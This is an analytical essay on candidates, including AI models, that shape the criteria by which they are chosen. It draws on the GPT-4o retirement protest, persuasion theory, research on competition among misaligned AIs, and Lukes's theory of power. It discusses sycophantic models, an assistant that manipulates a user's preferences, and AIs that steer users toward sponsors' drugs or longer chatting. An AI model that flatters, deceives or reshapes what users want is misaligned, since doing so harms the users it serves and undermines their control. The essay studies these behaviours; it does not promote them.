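# Candidates who shape the criteria by which they are chosen

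## What does it mean to shape the criteria of one's own selection?

Voters choose among politicians, customers choose among products, and people who build or buy AI systems choose among models. One reason to value such choices is that they give choosers power over the candidates, because a candidate has to offer what choosers want in order to win. But candidates can also influence the choosers. A campaign, an advertisement or a year of daily use may change what people know about the candidates, which considerations they weigh, and eventually what they want. Political scientists study this influence in elections, and computer scientists have begun to model it in recommender systems and chatbots.

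One contest of this kind began on 6–7 August 2025, when OpenAI made a new model, GPT-5, the default in its chatbot, ChatGPT, and withdrew an older one, GPT-4o, from most users. The launch demonstrations stressed software-engineering benchmarks and a lower rate of hallucinations (statements the model makes up), according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). Many users cared more about GPT-4o's friendly manner and missed it at once. "I don't care if your new model is smarter," one wrote in a protest post on X, collected in Lai's *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026). Within days OpenAI gave GPT-4o back to paying users. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had underestimated how much the things people liked in GPT-4o "matter to them, even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways" (quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT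 Following GPT-5 Criticism*). By his account, OpenAI had given too little weight to the criteria on which GPT-5 was not the better model.

Some users probably wanted a warm assistant before they ever opened ChatGPT. But Altman also said, in comments reported by Futurism, that hundreds of millions of people who had no relationship with the chatbot still "did get very used to" how it responded to them and validated them. If he is right, users judged GPT-5 partly by a standard they acquired from using GPT-4o. Lai's data cannot settle whether he is, since the posts begin on the day of the switch and come from only 381 accounts, when ChatGPT had a reported 700 million weekly users (Fortune, 2025).

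The selector is the person or group that chooses, such as a voter, a customer, or a human who approves an AI system for use. A candidate is an agent that competes to be chosen and gains from being chosen. The criteria are the considerations the selector uses to compare candidates and the weight it gives each. Criteria are endogenous when the contest they are used in has partly produced them.

### A scoring model

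Suppose the selector compares candidates on $n$ attributes. Candidate $c$ then gets the score

$$S(c) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k \, b_k(c)$$

where $w_k$ is the weight on attribute $k$ and $b_k(c)$ is the quality, between 0 and 1, that the selector believes $c$ to have on that attribute. The weights add up to 1. The true quality, $q_k(c)$, may differ from the believed one. The selector picks the candidate with the highest score.

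People rarely choose by adding up products, and the model leaves out a good deal, such as voters who will not consider a convicted candidate, whatever their other strengths. It is still useful because it separates several things that are all called winning people over.

Take two assistants, A and B, where each letter stands for the product together with the firm that sells it. The selector gives reliability a weight of 0.7 and warmth a weight of 0.3. A's true qualities are 0.8 for reliability and 0.4 for warmth, while B's are 0.5 and 0.9, and the selector initially knows this. A scores 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68 and B scores 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.62, so the selector chooses A.

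This kind of trade-off occurs in real models. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five language models, including GPT-4o, to give warmer answers. Across four sets of factual and medical questions, the chance of a wrong answer rose by 7.43 percentage points on average, and by 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. Training three of the models to be cold did no comparable damage, with changes ranging from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer. Most of the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a selector who looked only at those tests would have missed the loss of accuracy. A firm trying to build a warm assistant could quite easily end up with B.

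B now wants to win. The table lists what it might do.

| What B does | Weights (reliability, warmth) | Score of A | Score of B | What the selector believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.62 | The truth |
| Raises its reliability to 0.6 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.69 | The truth |
| Trains for the reliability test until it scores 0.6 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.69 | The truth about the test, a falsehood about reliability |
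| Makes its reliability look like 0.6 by false claims | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.69 | A falsehood |
| Moves the weights | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.70 | The truth |
| Gets A taken off the list | 0.7, 0.3 | none | 0.62 | The truth |

### Improving, gaming and deceiving

Competition is meant to bring about improvement. B actually becomes more reliable, and the selector updates its belief to match and gets a better assistant by the standard it already had. B needs to gain a little under 0.09 in reliability to overtake A.

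A candidate games fixed criteria by doing well on them without having the quality they were meant to detect. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, formally distinguish gaming from improvement. Improvement changes both a candidate's true quality and the prediction of it, while gaming changes only the prediction. In their example, a software company filters job applicants with an automatic classifier that counts contributions to open-source projects, and applicants who find out contribute more. If contributing makes people better engineers, those applicants have improved. If being a good engineer leads people to contribute more, but contributing doesn't make them better engineers, the extra contributions raise an applicant's score without raising their skill.

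Telling the two apart therefore takes causal knowledge. Miller and colleagues prove that anyone who designs a rule that rewards improvement must solve a causal inference problem. Removing every criterion that is merely a symptom of quality does not avoid this problem, because a rule based only on a symptom can still lead candidates to improve. In the example they construct, this happens because changing the cause and the symptom together is easier for candidates than faking the symptom alone.

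All this assumes a fixed target. The company wants engineering skill both before and after the applicants respond. The target is also fixed in the work by Kleinberg and Raghavan that *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) summarises. There the evaluator picks a linear scoring rule, in effect a set of weights, to steer candidates' effort to where it produces real improvement. A candidate that shapes criteria instead influences the weights the evaluator uses.

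A candidate can also act directly on the selector's beliefs. This can improve the choice, for example if the selector had underrated A's reliability and A produced honest evidence of it. It is deception when the candidate moves the belief away from the truth. Deception and gaming are hard to tell apart in practice, but roughly, a gamed test result is genuine and misleads, whereas a deceiver's claim is false. In the table, both leave the selector with an assistant worth 0.62 by the selector's own weights, when it could have had one worth 0.68.

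### Moving the weights, and setting the menu

B's remaining ways to win keep every belief about the two assistants true. B has to lower the weight on reliability from 0.7 to below 0.625, the value at which the two scores are equal, and it wins comfortably at 0.5.

A candidate can shape the criteria by priming, which changes how much weight a selector gives to a consideration without changing the selector's view of it. B might fill its advertisements with people talking through a bad day. The selector learns nothing new about A or B, but thinks of warmth more readily when choosing. Political parties have long had an incentive to do this. *Winning by priming* (Schoen, 2003) describes a party with the support of 20 percent of the electorate whose leading candidate is the favourite of 50 percent. Such a party has good reason to make the campaign about candidates, because it gains when voters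 give more thought to who should lead, even if nobody's opinion of the party or its leader changes. Political scientists have gathered a fair amount of evidence on how often campaigns succeed at this.

Framing is a related technique in which someone presents an issue so that one consideration seems to be the relevant one. B's maker could describe the purchase as choosing whom to talk to every evening, while A's maker could describe it as choosing whom to trust with a medical question. Both descriptions are fair, but a buyer who accepts either one will almost certainly choose that maker's product.

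The effects of priming and framing may wear off, after which the selector weighs the criteria as before and can regret the choice. A preference shift is a deeper change, in which the system serving or courting a person alters what that person wants. The selector comes to care more about warmth, or starts to care about something that had no weight before, and may never return to the earlier standard. The political theorist Steven Lukes counted this shaping of wants as a form of power in its own right.

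Another way to shape a choice is to control which options and issues come up. The selector can only pick from the candidates on offer, and an attribute nobody mentions effectively has a weight of zero. If A is missing from the list, B wins with the same 0.62 that lost before. If reliability never comes up, B wins by 0.9 to 0.4. OpenAI used this kind of control in August 2025 when it removed GPT-4o from the menu. One post in Lai's collection compared the company to a tyrannical parent who takes the plate away and tells the child what it wants. Lai argues that the loss of choice did much to turn private complaints into a collective protest about rights, though the study is observational and can only show that talk of lost choice and talk of rights went together.

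### The satisfied selector

Suppose B has moved the weights and won, and the selector looks back on the decision. It scores B at 0.70 and A at 0.60, so B was the right choice by a wide margin. It can check every fact it relied on and find each one correct. Nobody lied to it. By the weights it held before the contest, though, it gave up 0.68 for 0.62, a loss of 0.06, and nothing in its present view of the matter registers that loss. (The selector has not gained 0.02 by going from 0.68 to 0.70. The two figures come from different sets of weights, and comparing them means nothing.)

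The deceived selector is better off in one respect, because its own weights will lead it to switch to A once it learns the truth about B's reliability. Audits, benchmarks and fact-checking help by bringing believed quality closer to true quality. They do very little against a change of weights, because the selector already has the facts and still prefers B.

Participants in one experiment look rather like this selector. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a study in *Science* in which people asked chatbots for advice about personal conflicts. They preferred the sycophantic models, which flatter and agree, even when the advice was bad, and came away more convinced that they were right. It is unclear which row of the table this case belongs in. The participants may have mistaken bad advice for good, which is a false belief,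 or they may have cared more about being agreed with than about the advice. Their preference fits both explanations. To distinguish between them, researchers would have to tell participants plainly that the advice was bad and ask again which models they preferred.

The GPT-4o protest is mixed in the same way. Users called the successor models "cold" and "soulless", but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested that complaint and found that empathy was not what had changed. If that result holds up, some protesters objected because of a false belief about the new models, not because of how they weighted the criteria. The same paper cites one researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement, and it interprets the protest as grief over a lost attachment more than a judgment about capability. That interpretation doesn't seem to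 fit all the evidence. About 27 percent of the posts Lai studied expressed attachment, but about 13 percent described dependence on the model for work, including from users who had built their professional routines around its habits and had a practical reason to object.

The contest influenced later ones. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. By then only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day, according to company figures in Fortune (2026). But eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* reports that, according to OpenAI, feedback from the model's admirers had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personality. GPT-4o's manner thus became part of the standard for its successors. That standard was endogenous to the extent that users had acquired their taste for this manner from GPT-4o itself.

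### Which weights should count?

People learn what matters to them partly by trying things, so the selector's original weights are not necessarily the real ones, and B's victory was not necessarily a kind of theft. A selector who expected to care only about correct answers may find, after a month, that it never consults an assistant it dislikes, and may sensibly raise the weight on warmth. Its new weights could be exactly those of a selector whom B had worn down with advertising, in which case the formula would give both the same scores.

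*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) treats the problem more generally. In one example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant, trained to maximise her future satisfaction, finds that soothing her worries about health works better than nagging. She ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though her earlier self would have been horrified. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no course of action is best by every set of preferences the person could come to have. The contest between A and B is ambiguous in this sense, since the old weights favour A by 0.06 and the new ones favour B by 0.10.

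Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which preferences an AI system should serve, and find fault with all of them. Serving the initial preferences can lock a person into views they would have outgrown. Serving the final ones lets the system produce whatever preferences are easiest to satisfy. A more cautious rule allows influence only if the result is at least as good as leaving the person alone, judged by every set of preferences. It would forbid B's move, because the result scores lower under the old weights, but in many settings it permits only inaction. They also observe that influence that looked sinister can look like help when the story around an example changes but the mathematics stays the same. If so, we can't tell from the numbers alone whether B taught the selector something or manipulated it.

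Two questions remain, for elections and markets as much as for AI systems. Which weights should count, those the selector gave its criteria before the contest or after it? And if the winner supplied the weights by which it won, who controlled the choice?

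## Why might choosing among rivals be a form of control?

Voters can control politicians by voting out those who do badly, which gives incumbents a reason to do well. They can also choose someone who would serve them well anyway, because she is able or honest, or shares their goals. Fearon (2012), in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, called the first method sanctioning poor performance and the second selecting good types. The chapter, which dates from 1999, argues that elections work mainly by selection. The threat of punishment is weak because voters see little of what officeholders do and often can't tell whether it served them. But candidates differ, and voters can partly tell them apart.

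The threat also has a credibility problem. A voter who thinks ahead chooses whoever looks likely to do better next term, so she won't throw out a capable incumbent just to punish her. The two aims coincide if the bad type is the type that shirks, because a record of shirking is then both a reason to punish and evidence about the next term. Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025) study this case in *Replacement and Reputation*. Some politicians in their model always make an effort, while opportunists may shirk, and voters watch performance and decide whether to replace the incumbent. Good long-run outcomes are always attainable. Where conditions favour incentives, effort can last, although some equilibria still involve long-run shirking. Where conditions are less favourable, voters never fully discipline the opportunists, and good outcomes depend mainly on selecting politicians who always make an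 effort.

Selection has drawbacks even when it works. Maskin and Tirole, in *The Politician and the Judge*, point out that re-election lets the public screen and discipline officials, but may also lead officials to pander to public opinion and neglect the welfare of minorities. Officials who pander still take public opinion as given, unlike candidates who shape the criteria by which they are chosen.

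In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter defined democracy as an arrangement in which people acquire the power to decide by competing for votes. He also held that the popular will is largely manufactured, much as advertisers manufacture demand, and called it "the product and not the motive power of the political process". The two views are consistent, because his definition requires only that rivals can compete and that voters can install one and remove another. An election can satisfy this definition even if the winner supplied the opinions that the voters expressed. Anyone who claims that competition also makes candidates serve the people who choose needs to explain how. Economists who study persuasion have worked out the most precise explanation.

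### How rivalry brings out information

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2009) ask when one person can change another's action by controlling information alone. A sender decides in advance what evidence to produce. The receiver knows what the sender decided, sees the evidence, updates her beliefs correctly and then does what is best for herself. Kamenica and Gentzkow take her preferences and initial beliefs as given.

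A courtroom example shows how much power this leaves the sender. Suppose two thirds of defendants are guilty, and the judge cares only about reaching the right verdict. With no evidence, she convicts everyone and is right two thirds of the time. The defence lawyer then commissions a forensic test that clears every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones. Half of those it clears are guilty, so the judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting them. Suppose she acquits. The acquittal rate rises from zero to two thirds, even though the judge knows exactly how the test works and is still right only two thirds of the time.

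An AI that advises a user without a rival is in the lawyer's position. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) models a user who wants to guess a series of yes-or-no facts correctly and an AI that knows them all but wants as many "yes" guesses as possible. If the facts are independent, the AI's best strategy leaves the user no better off than guessing unaided. For any pattern of facts, the user's expected number of correct guesses can rise by at most half.

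These models assume that the sender commits to a rule for producing evidence and cannot depart from it later. Kamenica (2019) notes that the same outcomes arise under a weaker assumption, in which the sender publicly chooses how much to find out and then decides which verifiable findings to disclose.

Suppose the prosecutor in the courtroom example can also commission a test. He gets 2 when the judge convicts a guilty defendant, 1 when she convicts an innocent one and nothing when she acquits. The defence's test gives him an average of 0.67. A test that always revealed the truth would give him 1.33, so he commissions one. The defence cannot take that information away from the judge. She now reaches the right verdict every time, although neither lawyer wanted that for its own sake.

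Rivalry doesn't always have this effect. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) find that competition can make senders reveal more or less. They identify the condition under which rivals reveal at least as much as they would if they colluded, whatever the senders want. Roughly, each sender must be able to produce any more informative outcome alone, as the prosecutor could. If two firms each hold half of a dataset, and either half is useless without the other, neither firm can inform a customer alone, and both may stay silent.

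Au and Kawai (2020), in *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders*, show that when similar senders compete to be chosen by a receiver, each discloses more about the quality of its proposal as rivals are added, and disclosure becomes full as their number approaches infinity. Experiments with people support the direction of this effect more than its full extent. In *Competition in Persuasion An Experiment* (2021), two senders revealed more than one did, but not everything.

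### Competition among misaligned AIs

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to AI. They ask whether a user can get the benefits of a perfectly aligned AI, one whose goals exactly match hers, when every available AI has different goals.

The user has to choose an action $a$, and the best action depends on a state of the world $y$ that she can't observe. Her utility is $u(a,y)$, a number between 0 and 1. There are $k$ AIs, and AI $i$ has its own utility $U_i(a,y)$. The AIs have information that she lacks, and she may have some that they lack. For example, the user might be a doctor choosing a drug, where the state is the patient's condition and the AIs have learned from far more medical data than she could read.

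Each AI commits to a conversation rule, which specifies what it will say next, whatever has been said so far. A company does something similar when it trains a model and releases it with fixed weights. Collina and colleagues mostly treat the companies as the strategic players, but their mathematics applies equally to AIs that pursue goals of their own.

Their central assumption is the market alignment condition. It requires that some weighted mix of the AIs' utilities comes close to the user's. Formally, there must be weights $\alpha_i \ge 0$ that add up to 1, and a constant $c$, such that

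$$\left|\,\sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i\, U_i(a,y) + c - u(a,y)\,\right| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } a \text{ and } y.$$

The weights $\alpha_i$ apply to the AIs' goals, not to a selector's criteria. These weights must exist, but nobody needs to know their values. The number $\varepsilon$ is the worst-case gap between the user's utility and the best mix of the AIs' goals.

Suppose each drug company sponsors one medical AI, whose objective rewards good patient outcomes but adds a bonus whenever the doctor prescribes the sponsor's drug. No single AI is trustworthy. But every drug has exactly one maker, so exactly one AI gets the bonus whichever drug the doctor prescribes. If the bonuses are equal, the average bonus across the AIs is the same for every prescription, so the constant $c$ accounts for it and $\varepsilon$ is zero.

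The condition could also hold because developers aim at the user's utility and miss at random. Collina and colleagues prove that if the errors are independent and average out to zero, the condition holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ once

$$k > \frac{\ln(2|A||Y|) - \ln \delta}{2\varepsilon^2},$$

where $|A|$ and $|Y|$ are the numbers of actions and states. For ten actions, ten states, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this gives 415 AIs. Fewer may be enough in practice, because the formula uses equal weights and covers the worst case. Still, the market for leading models has nothing like 415 independent developers, so the version in which commercial biases offset one another seems the more promising.

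### The selection game and its guarantee

Collina and colleagues analyse several games, including ones in which the user consults every AI. The one closest to an election or a purchase is the best-AI selection game:

1. The AIs commit to their conversation rules simultaneously.
2. The user evaluates all of them and picks the one that gives her the highest expected utility.
3. She talks only to that AI, uses it as well as possible, and acts.
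4. Everyone receives their utility, including the AIs she did not pick, because they too care about what she does.

A Nash equilibrium of this game is a situation in which no AI could gain by changing its rule while the others keep theirs. By Theorem 6 of the paper, the user gets at least $u^* - 2\varepsilon$ in every such equilibrium, where $u^*$ is what she would get from a single perfectly aligned AI.

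The proof is short. Suppose that in some equilibrium she gets less than that, and call her utility there $u_{eq}$.

1. Any of the AIs could switch to the rule that a perfectly aligned AI would use. The user would then pick that AI, since $u^*$ is more than anything else on offer gives her.
2. What happens next doesn't depend on which AI switched, because she talks only to the one she picks and the rule is the same.
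3. Since this is an equilibrium, no AI gains by switching. Each AI's expected utility after the switch is therefore no higher than it was before.
4. Multiply each of these inequalities by $\alpha_i$ and add them up. The weighted mix of the AIs' utilities is also no higher after the switch.
5. That mix equals the user's utility minus $c$, give or take $\varepsilon$. After the switch it is at least $u^* - c - \varepsilon$, and before the switch it was at most $u_{eq} - c + \varepsilon$.
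6. So $u^* - c - \varepsilon \le u_{eq} - c + \varepsilon$, which means that $u_{eq} \ge u^* - 2\varepsilon$. This contradicts the supposition.

If the user were doing badly by more than $2\varepsilon$, the AIs would also be doing badly on weighted average, and at least one of them would gain by serving her perfectly. The user only has to take the best offer; she doesn't need to punish any AI, and none of them has to be good.

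One set of utilities that Collina and colleagues constructed for their simulations can be worked through by hand. In each of three possible situations, the user gets 0.92 from the best action and 0.78 from a safe action. Every AI gets 0.70 from the safe action. When the user takes the best action, one AI gets 0.95 and the others get 0.10, and the AI that benefits is different in each situation. If the three situations are equally likely and every AI starts by recommending the safe action, the bidding can go as follows.

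| Offer the user accepts | User | AI 1 | AI 2 | AI 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the safe action | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| AI 1 recommends her best action in situation 1 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AI 2 recommends it in situations 1 and 2 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| AI 3 recommends it in all three | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

AI 1 defects because it gains from doing so. AI 2 then outbids it to get its own favoured outcome, and AI 3 outbids AI 2. A challenger can only win by making the user better off than she already is, so her utility rises at every step. The AIs end up with 0.38 each, when they could have had 0.70 each by colluding. The theorem does not cover collusion because it considers only one AI changing its rule at a time.

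### How well do mixtures of AIs match people?

Collina and colleagues tested the market alignment condition on three datasets. For ETHICS, a collection of moral scenarios, GPT-4.1 mini played the human and scored 1,000 cases. GPT-4.1 then reworded the instructions in 100 ways, and each rewording produced one imperfectly aligned AI. For MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, the target was the average rating by real people, and the AIs were again 100 variants of one prompt.

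With all 100 AIs available, the best convex mix (non-negative weights that add up to 1) had a mean squared error about 52 percent lower than that of the best single AI on ETHICS and about 71 percent lower on MovieLens. Dropping the requirement that the weights add up to 1 increased the MovieLens reduction to about 75 percent. Simple averaging did poorly, and was worse than the best single AI on MovieLens. The results were similar when the researchers replaced the reworded prompts with more varied prompts for personas such as a utilitarian, a legal analyst or a fan of action films.

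OpinionQA draws on Pew Research surveys of Americans. In a comparison of individual respondents with nine language models, the best non-negative mix of models consistently matched people better than the best single model, and the match generally improved with more models.

These results support the claim that a mixture can be better aligned than any of its parts. They are weaker evidence that the guarantee would matter much in practice. The ETHICS "human" is a language model, and in the main test the AIs are rewordings of its instructions, so a mixture of them was likely to come close to it. Squared error also makes the gains look bigger than they are. A 52 percent reduction in squared error means the typical error shrank by about 31 percent. More importantly, the theorem depends on the worst error over all actions and states, while these tests measure average error, which can be much smaller.

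The researchers also computed equilibria for small versions of the selection game, with up to six AIs and a single round of communication. The user's utility never fell below the theoretical floor. It was usually higher, but sometimes equaled the floor exactly, so no better general bound is possible. In most cases, going from one AI to two already brought a significant gain, which is encouraging for markets with few competitors. These simulations confirm that the mathematics works when the players behave as assumed, but they don't test whether real companies or AIs behave that way.

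### Many users with different goals

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to many users who want different things and to providers with different information. The result depends on whether providers can offer each user a different conversation rule.

If they can, a version of the guarantee holds for every user separately. A provider's utility must be roughly a sum of parts, one for each user's action, and each user's utility must be close to a weighted mix of the parts that concern her. In every equilibrium user $i$ then gets at least

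$$u_i^* - 2\varepsilon_U - 2\varepsilon_P\,\mu_i.$$

Here $u_i^*$ is the utility a perfectly aligned provider could give her using only information that all the relevant providers share. $\varepsilon_U$ is the error in matching her utility, and $\varepsilon_P$ is the error in splitting up the providers' utilities. The factor $\mu_i$ is large if the providers whose goals matter for matching hers care little about what she does. The reasoning is the same as before, except that a provider can now win over one badly served user without changing what it tells anyone else.

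If every user gets the same rule, competition can fail completely. Suppose there are two providers and two users. Each provider gains 0.25 if its own favoured user acts on the truth, and 0.75 if the other user plays safe. A user gets 1 for acting on the truth and 0.1 for playing safe, and there are too many possible states for guessing to be worthwhile. Informing one user means informing both, so both providers stay silent, and each user gets 0.1 instead of a possible 1. A stricter condition, that each provider's utility is close to a weighted sum of the users' utilities, rules out such cases if providers can reveal everything they know.

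On OpinionQA, with demographic groups as the users, the stricter condition seemed harder to meet, since fitting errors were 30 to 40 percent larger than for the weaker condition. Some groups were also harder to match than others, and among political ideologies the very conservative group was consistently the hardest. Adding a user can destroy the existing users' guarantees under a common rule, but not under personalised rules.

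Personalisation is a safeguard in this model. But the model holds every existing user's preferences fixed, so it leaves out the possibility that a provider with a long memory of a user also learns how to change what she wants.

### What the user must know and the AIs must be able to do

The user in the selection game knows each AI's conversation rule well enough to work out how she would fare with it. Collina and colleagues suggest that she learns this indirectly, from how a product has responded to her and to others. Their proof allows for some error. If her estimate of each AI's value to her is off by up to $\eta$, she will still notice the ideal rule when it beats the current offer by more than $2\eta$, so the guaranteed limit on her loss becomes the larger of $2\varepsilon$ and $2\eta$. An error of 0.05 would allow a loss of 0.10 even in a perfectly balanced market. Some error is likely,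 since the warm models trained by Ibrahim and colleagues lost accuracy while mostly keeping their scores on standard tests.

She also has to draw the right conclusions from what the AI tells her, and the AIs have to reach an equilibrium. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that both requirements are unrealistic, since equilibria are computationally hard to find even in simpler games.

The proof also requires that every AI be able to adopt the rule a perfectly aligned AI would use, if that were in its interest. This is plausible for a company that has been steering users towards its sponsor's drug and could stop. It is less plausible for a company whose model is misaligned because nobody knows how to train a better one, since that company can't make the winning offer even though it would like to.

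### A bias that every candidate shares

The market alignment condition is easiest to satisfy when the candidates' biases point in different directions. Take two AIs with opposite biases $b$ and $-b$, and let both also have a bias $s$:

$$U_1 = u + b + s, \qquad U_2 = u - b + s.$$

With equal weights, the average of the two is $u + s$, because the opposite biases cancel and the shared one remains. A shared bias does no harm if it is the same for every outcome, because the constant $c$ absorbs it. But suppose $s$ varies between 0 and 0.3 depending on what the user does. The best constant is then $-0.15$, which leaves an error of up to 0.15 in either direction. So $\varepsilon$ can be 0.15, and the guarantee allows a loss of 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding more AIs with the same $s$ does not reduce this error, though unequal weights could help if $s$ happened to vary with $b$.

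Such a bias could come from a common business model or from common training methods, for example if every developer trained its AI to win users' approval. Suppose a user can choose between two AI assistants, and decides every evening whether to go on chatting or to stop. On 40 percent of evenings stopping is better for her, with a value of 0.60 against 0.35, and on the other evenings the numbers are reversed. The AIs can tell which kind of evening it is, but she can't. Without advice she always goes on chatting and averages 0.50. With honest advice she would average 0.60. But both AIs value her chatting at an extra 0.3, so on an evening when she should stop, they get 0.65 if she chats and 0.60 if she doesn't. Neither gains by telling her to stop, so she still averages 0.50 however often she switches between them.

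A good reply to this argument is that politicians and firms usually gain from winning, whereas an AI in the game of Collina and colleagues cares about what the user does and gets nothing for winning as such. In the chatting example, an AI that started giving honest advice would lose 0.05 on 40 percent of evenings, or 0.02 on average. If having the user as a customer is worth more than 0.02, the AI she hasn't picked should offer honest advice and take her from its rival. More generally, adding a reward for winning to the proof strengthens the guarantee, and a large enough reward removes the loss altogether. Competition therefore fails to curb a shared bias only if the candidates care more about steering the selector than about winning, if they can't get rid of the bias, or if the selector can't see that a rival has done so. The last may be common. Honest advice is worth 0.10 more to this user,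 but she may not notice the better offer if her estimate of each AI can be off by more than 0.05.

### If the candidates change the user's utility

All of these results treat $u$ as fixed, as Kamenica and Gentzkow did. They don't address candidates who can change $u$, so what follows is an inference, though a fairly direct one. The theorem applies to whatever utility the user has when she evaluates the AIs. If the AIs have already changed $u$ into some $u'$, the theorem guarantees that she does nearly as well by $u'$ as a perfectly aligned AI would let her, but it implies nothing about how she does by $u$.

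A change that suits the candidates can make the guarantee look stronger. Suppose that after some months the user in the example has come to value chatting as much as the AIs want her to, so that her utility is now $u + s$. The average of the two AIs' utilities now equals hers, so $\varepsilon$ drops from 0.15 to zero, and the theorem guarantees that she does as well as she would with a perfectly aligned AI. She still chats every evening. This is the best she can do under her new utility, but she still loses 0.10 under her old one. The reward for winning no longer helps her either, because a rival's honest advice would give her no reason to switch.

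## Is changing what a chooser wants a form of power?

A user who has come to want what her AI assistants steer her toward has no complaint and can leave at any time. Steven Lukes argued in a short 1974 essay that someone may still have power over a person in this position. *Power* (Lukes, 2005) reprints the essay almost unchanged and adds two chapters that defend and correct it.

The essay contributed to a dispute about who ran American cities. The political scientist Robert Dahl had studied decisions in New Haven on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations, and counted who got their way. Different people prevailed on different issues, so he concluded that no single elite governed the city. Lukes objected that this method detects only the most visible kind of power.

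### The three dimensions

In a hypothetical town election, one candidate promises to make a dirty factory clean up its smoke, the other promises to leave the factory alone, and the second candidate wins. Lukes would count this as one-dimensional power, because two sides want different things, they fight openly over a decision, and one of them prevails. Dahl's method, which treats people's interests as the preferences they express by taking part in politics, works well here.

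Now suppose that residents grumble about the smoke, but neither party will nominate anyone who raises the subject. Residents can vote freely, but the factory can't lose. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, two critics of Dahl's school, called a choice that stifles a challenge like this a nondecision. On their two-dimensional view, a researcher has to study the decisions a town makes and also look for grievances that never reached the ballot. If she finds none, she must presume that people agree.

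Lukes rejected that presumption. The residents may have no grievance because they have never imagined the town without smoke, or because they have learned to see smoke as a sign of good wages. Any candidate is free to raise the subject, but none does because it would win no votes. Three-dimensional power shapes what people notice, believe and want, so that no grievance forms. For Lukes, getting others to have the desires you want them to have is "the supreme exercise of power". Such cases involve a latent conflict between the interests of the powerful and the real interests of the people they exclude, which are what those people would want if they could choose independently of that power.

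Dahl wrote that leaders "do not merely respond to the preferences of constituents" but also shape them, though his method did not take this into account. He also argued that voters control officials indirectly, because officials think ahead to the next election. Lukes replied that an elite can control officials in the same way. A politician who avoids proposals that would anger voters may also avoid those that would anger the town's largest employer.

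### Air pollution in Gary, Indiana

Crenson (1971) asked in *The un-politics of air pollution* why many American cities were slow to make dirty air a political issue. He compared two neighbouring Indiana cities that were equally polluted and similar in population. East Chicago acted in 1949, while Gary waited until 1962. East Chicago had several steel companies and no strong party organisation. Gary had a strong party organisation and depended on one company, U.S. Steel, which had built the city.

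In Lukes's account, U.S. Steel kept air pollution off the agenda for years largely by doing nothing. Its reputation for power was enough to discourage people from raising the issue. When activists approached the company's executives, the executives agreed that air pollution was terrible but took no position. One activist said that something might have been accomplished "if only there had been a fight."

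Crenson then tested his explanation using interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. The pollution issue tended to do badly where industry had a reputation for power. It also tended to do badly where business development was a local concern, so activists who promote one subject may displace another.

Crenson's study is better evidence of suppressed complaints than of altered wants. Gary had activists who wanted cleaner air and said so, and Lukes places the study on the border between the two-dimensional and three-dimensional views. It goes beyond the two-dimensional view partly because Crenson argues that local institutions influence what people choose to care about, and that a minority opinion with no outlet in politics has little chance of becoming the majority view. This is plausible, but interviews with leaders are only indirect evidence of what residents wanted.

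Gary's water was also polluted, and it remained so after Richard Hatcher, an insurgent politician, became mayor in 1968. Greer set out to explain why in *Obstacles to Taming Corporate Polluters*. U.S. Steel's plant still dominated the local economy.

### Mechanism, counterfactual and real interests

Anyone who claims that a candidate has exercised three-dimensional power over a selector has to show how the candidate influenced the selector's wants, and give good reason to think that the selector would otherwise have wanted something else and that the influence conflicts with the selector's real interests.

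In an open fight, the counterfactual is easy to establish because the losers have already made clear what they would have preferred. In Gary, it rests on the fact that hardly anyone disputes that people have an interest in not being poisoned, and that comparable cities where industry was less dominant did act against pollution. Lukes also assumes that clean air would not have put residents out of work. Without that assumption, a steelworker who kept quiet about the smoke may have preferred the wages to clean air.

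The assistant that won by moving the weight on reliability from 0.7 to 0.5 is a harder case. Its advertising would be the mechanism, and an experiment could supply the counterfactual by comparing buyers who saw the advertisements with similar buyers who didn't. But the experiment would not establish that a weight of 0.7 better serves the buyers' real interests, because wanting a warm assistant is reasonable.

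Lukes suggests two kinds of indirect evidence of what people would otherwise want. One is how they behave when the power over them weakens, as it did in Czechoslovakia in 1968. The other is whether they take opportunities to escape. In India, low castes often adopted Brahmin customs to rise, and many Untouchables converted to religions that preached equality, even though the caste system can look universally accepted. Adopting Brahmin customs is ambiguous evidence, since people who climb a hierarchy may also believe in it. Lukes concedes that such indirect evidence is never conclusive.

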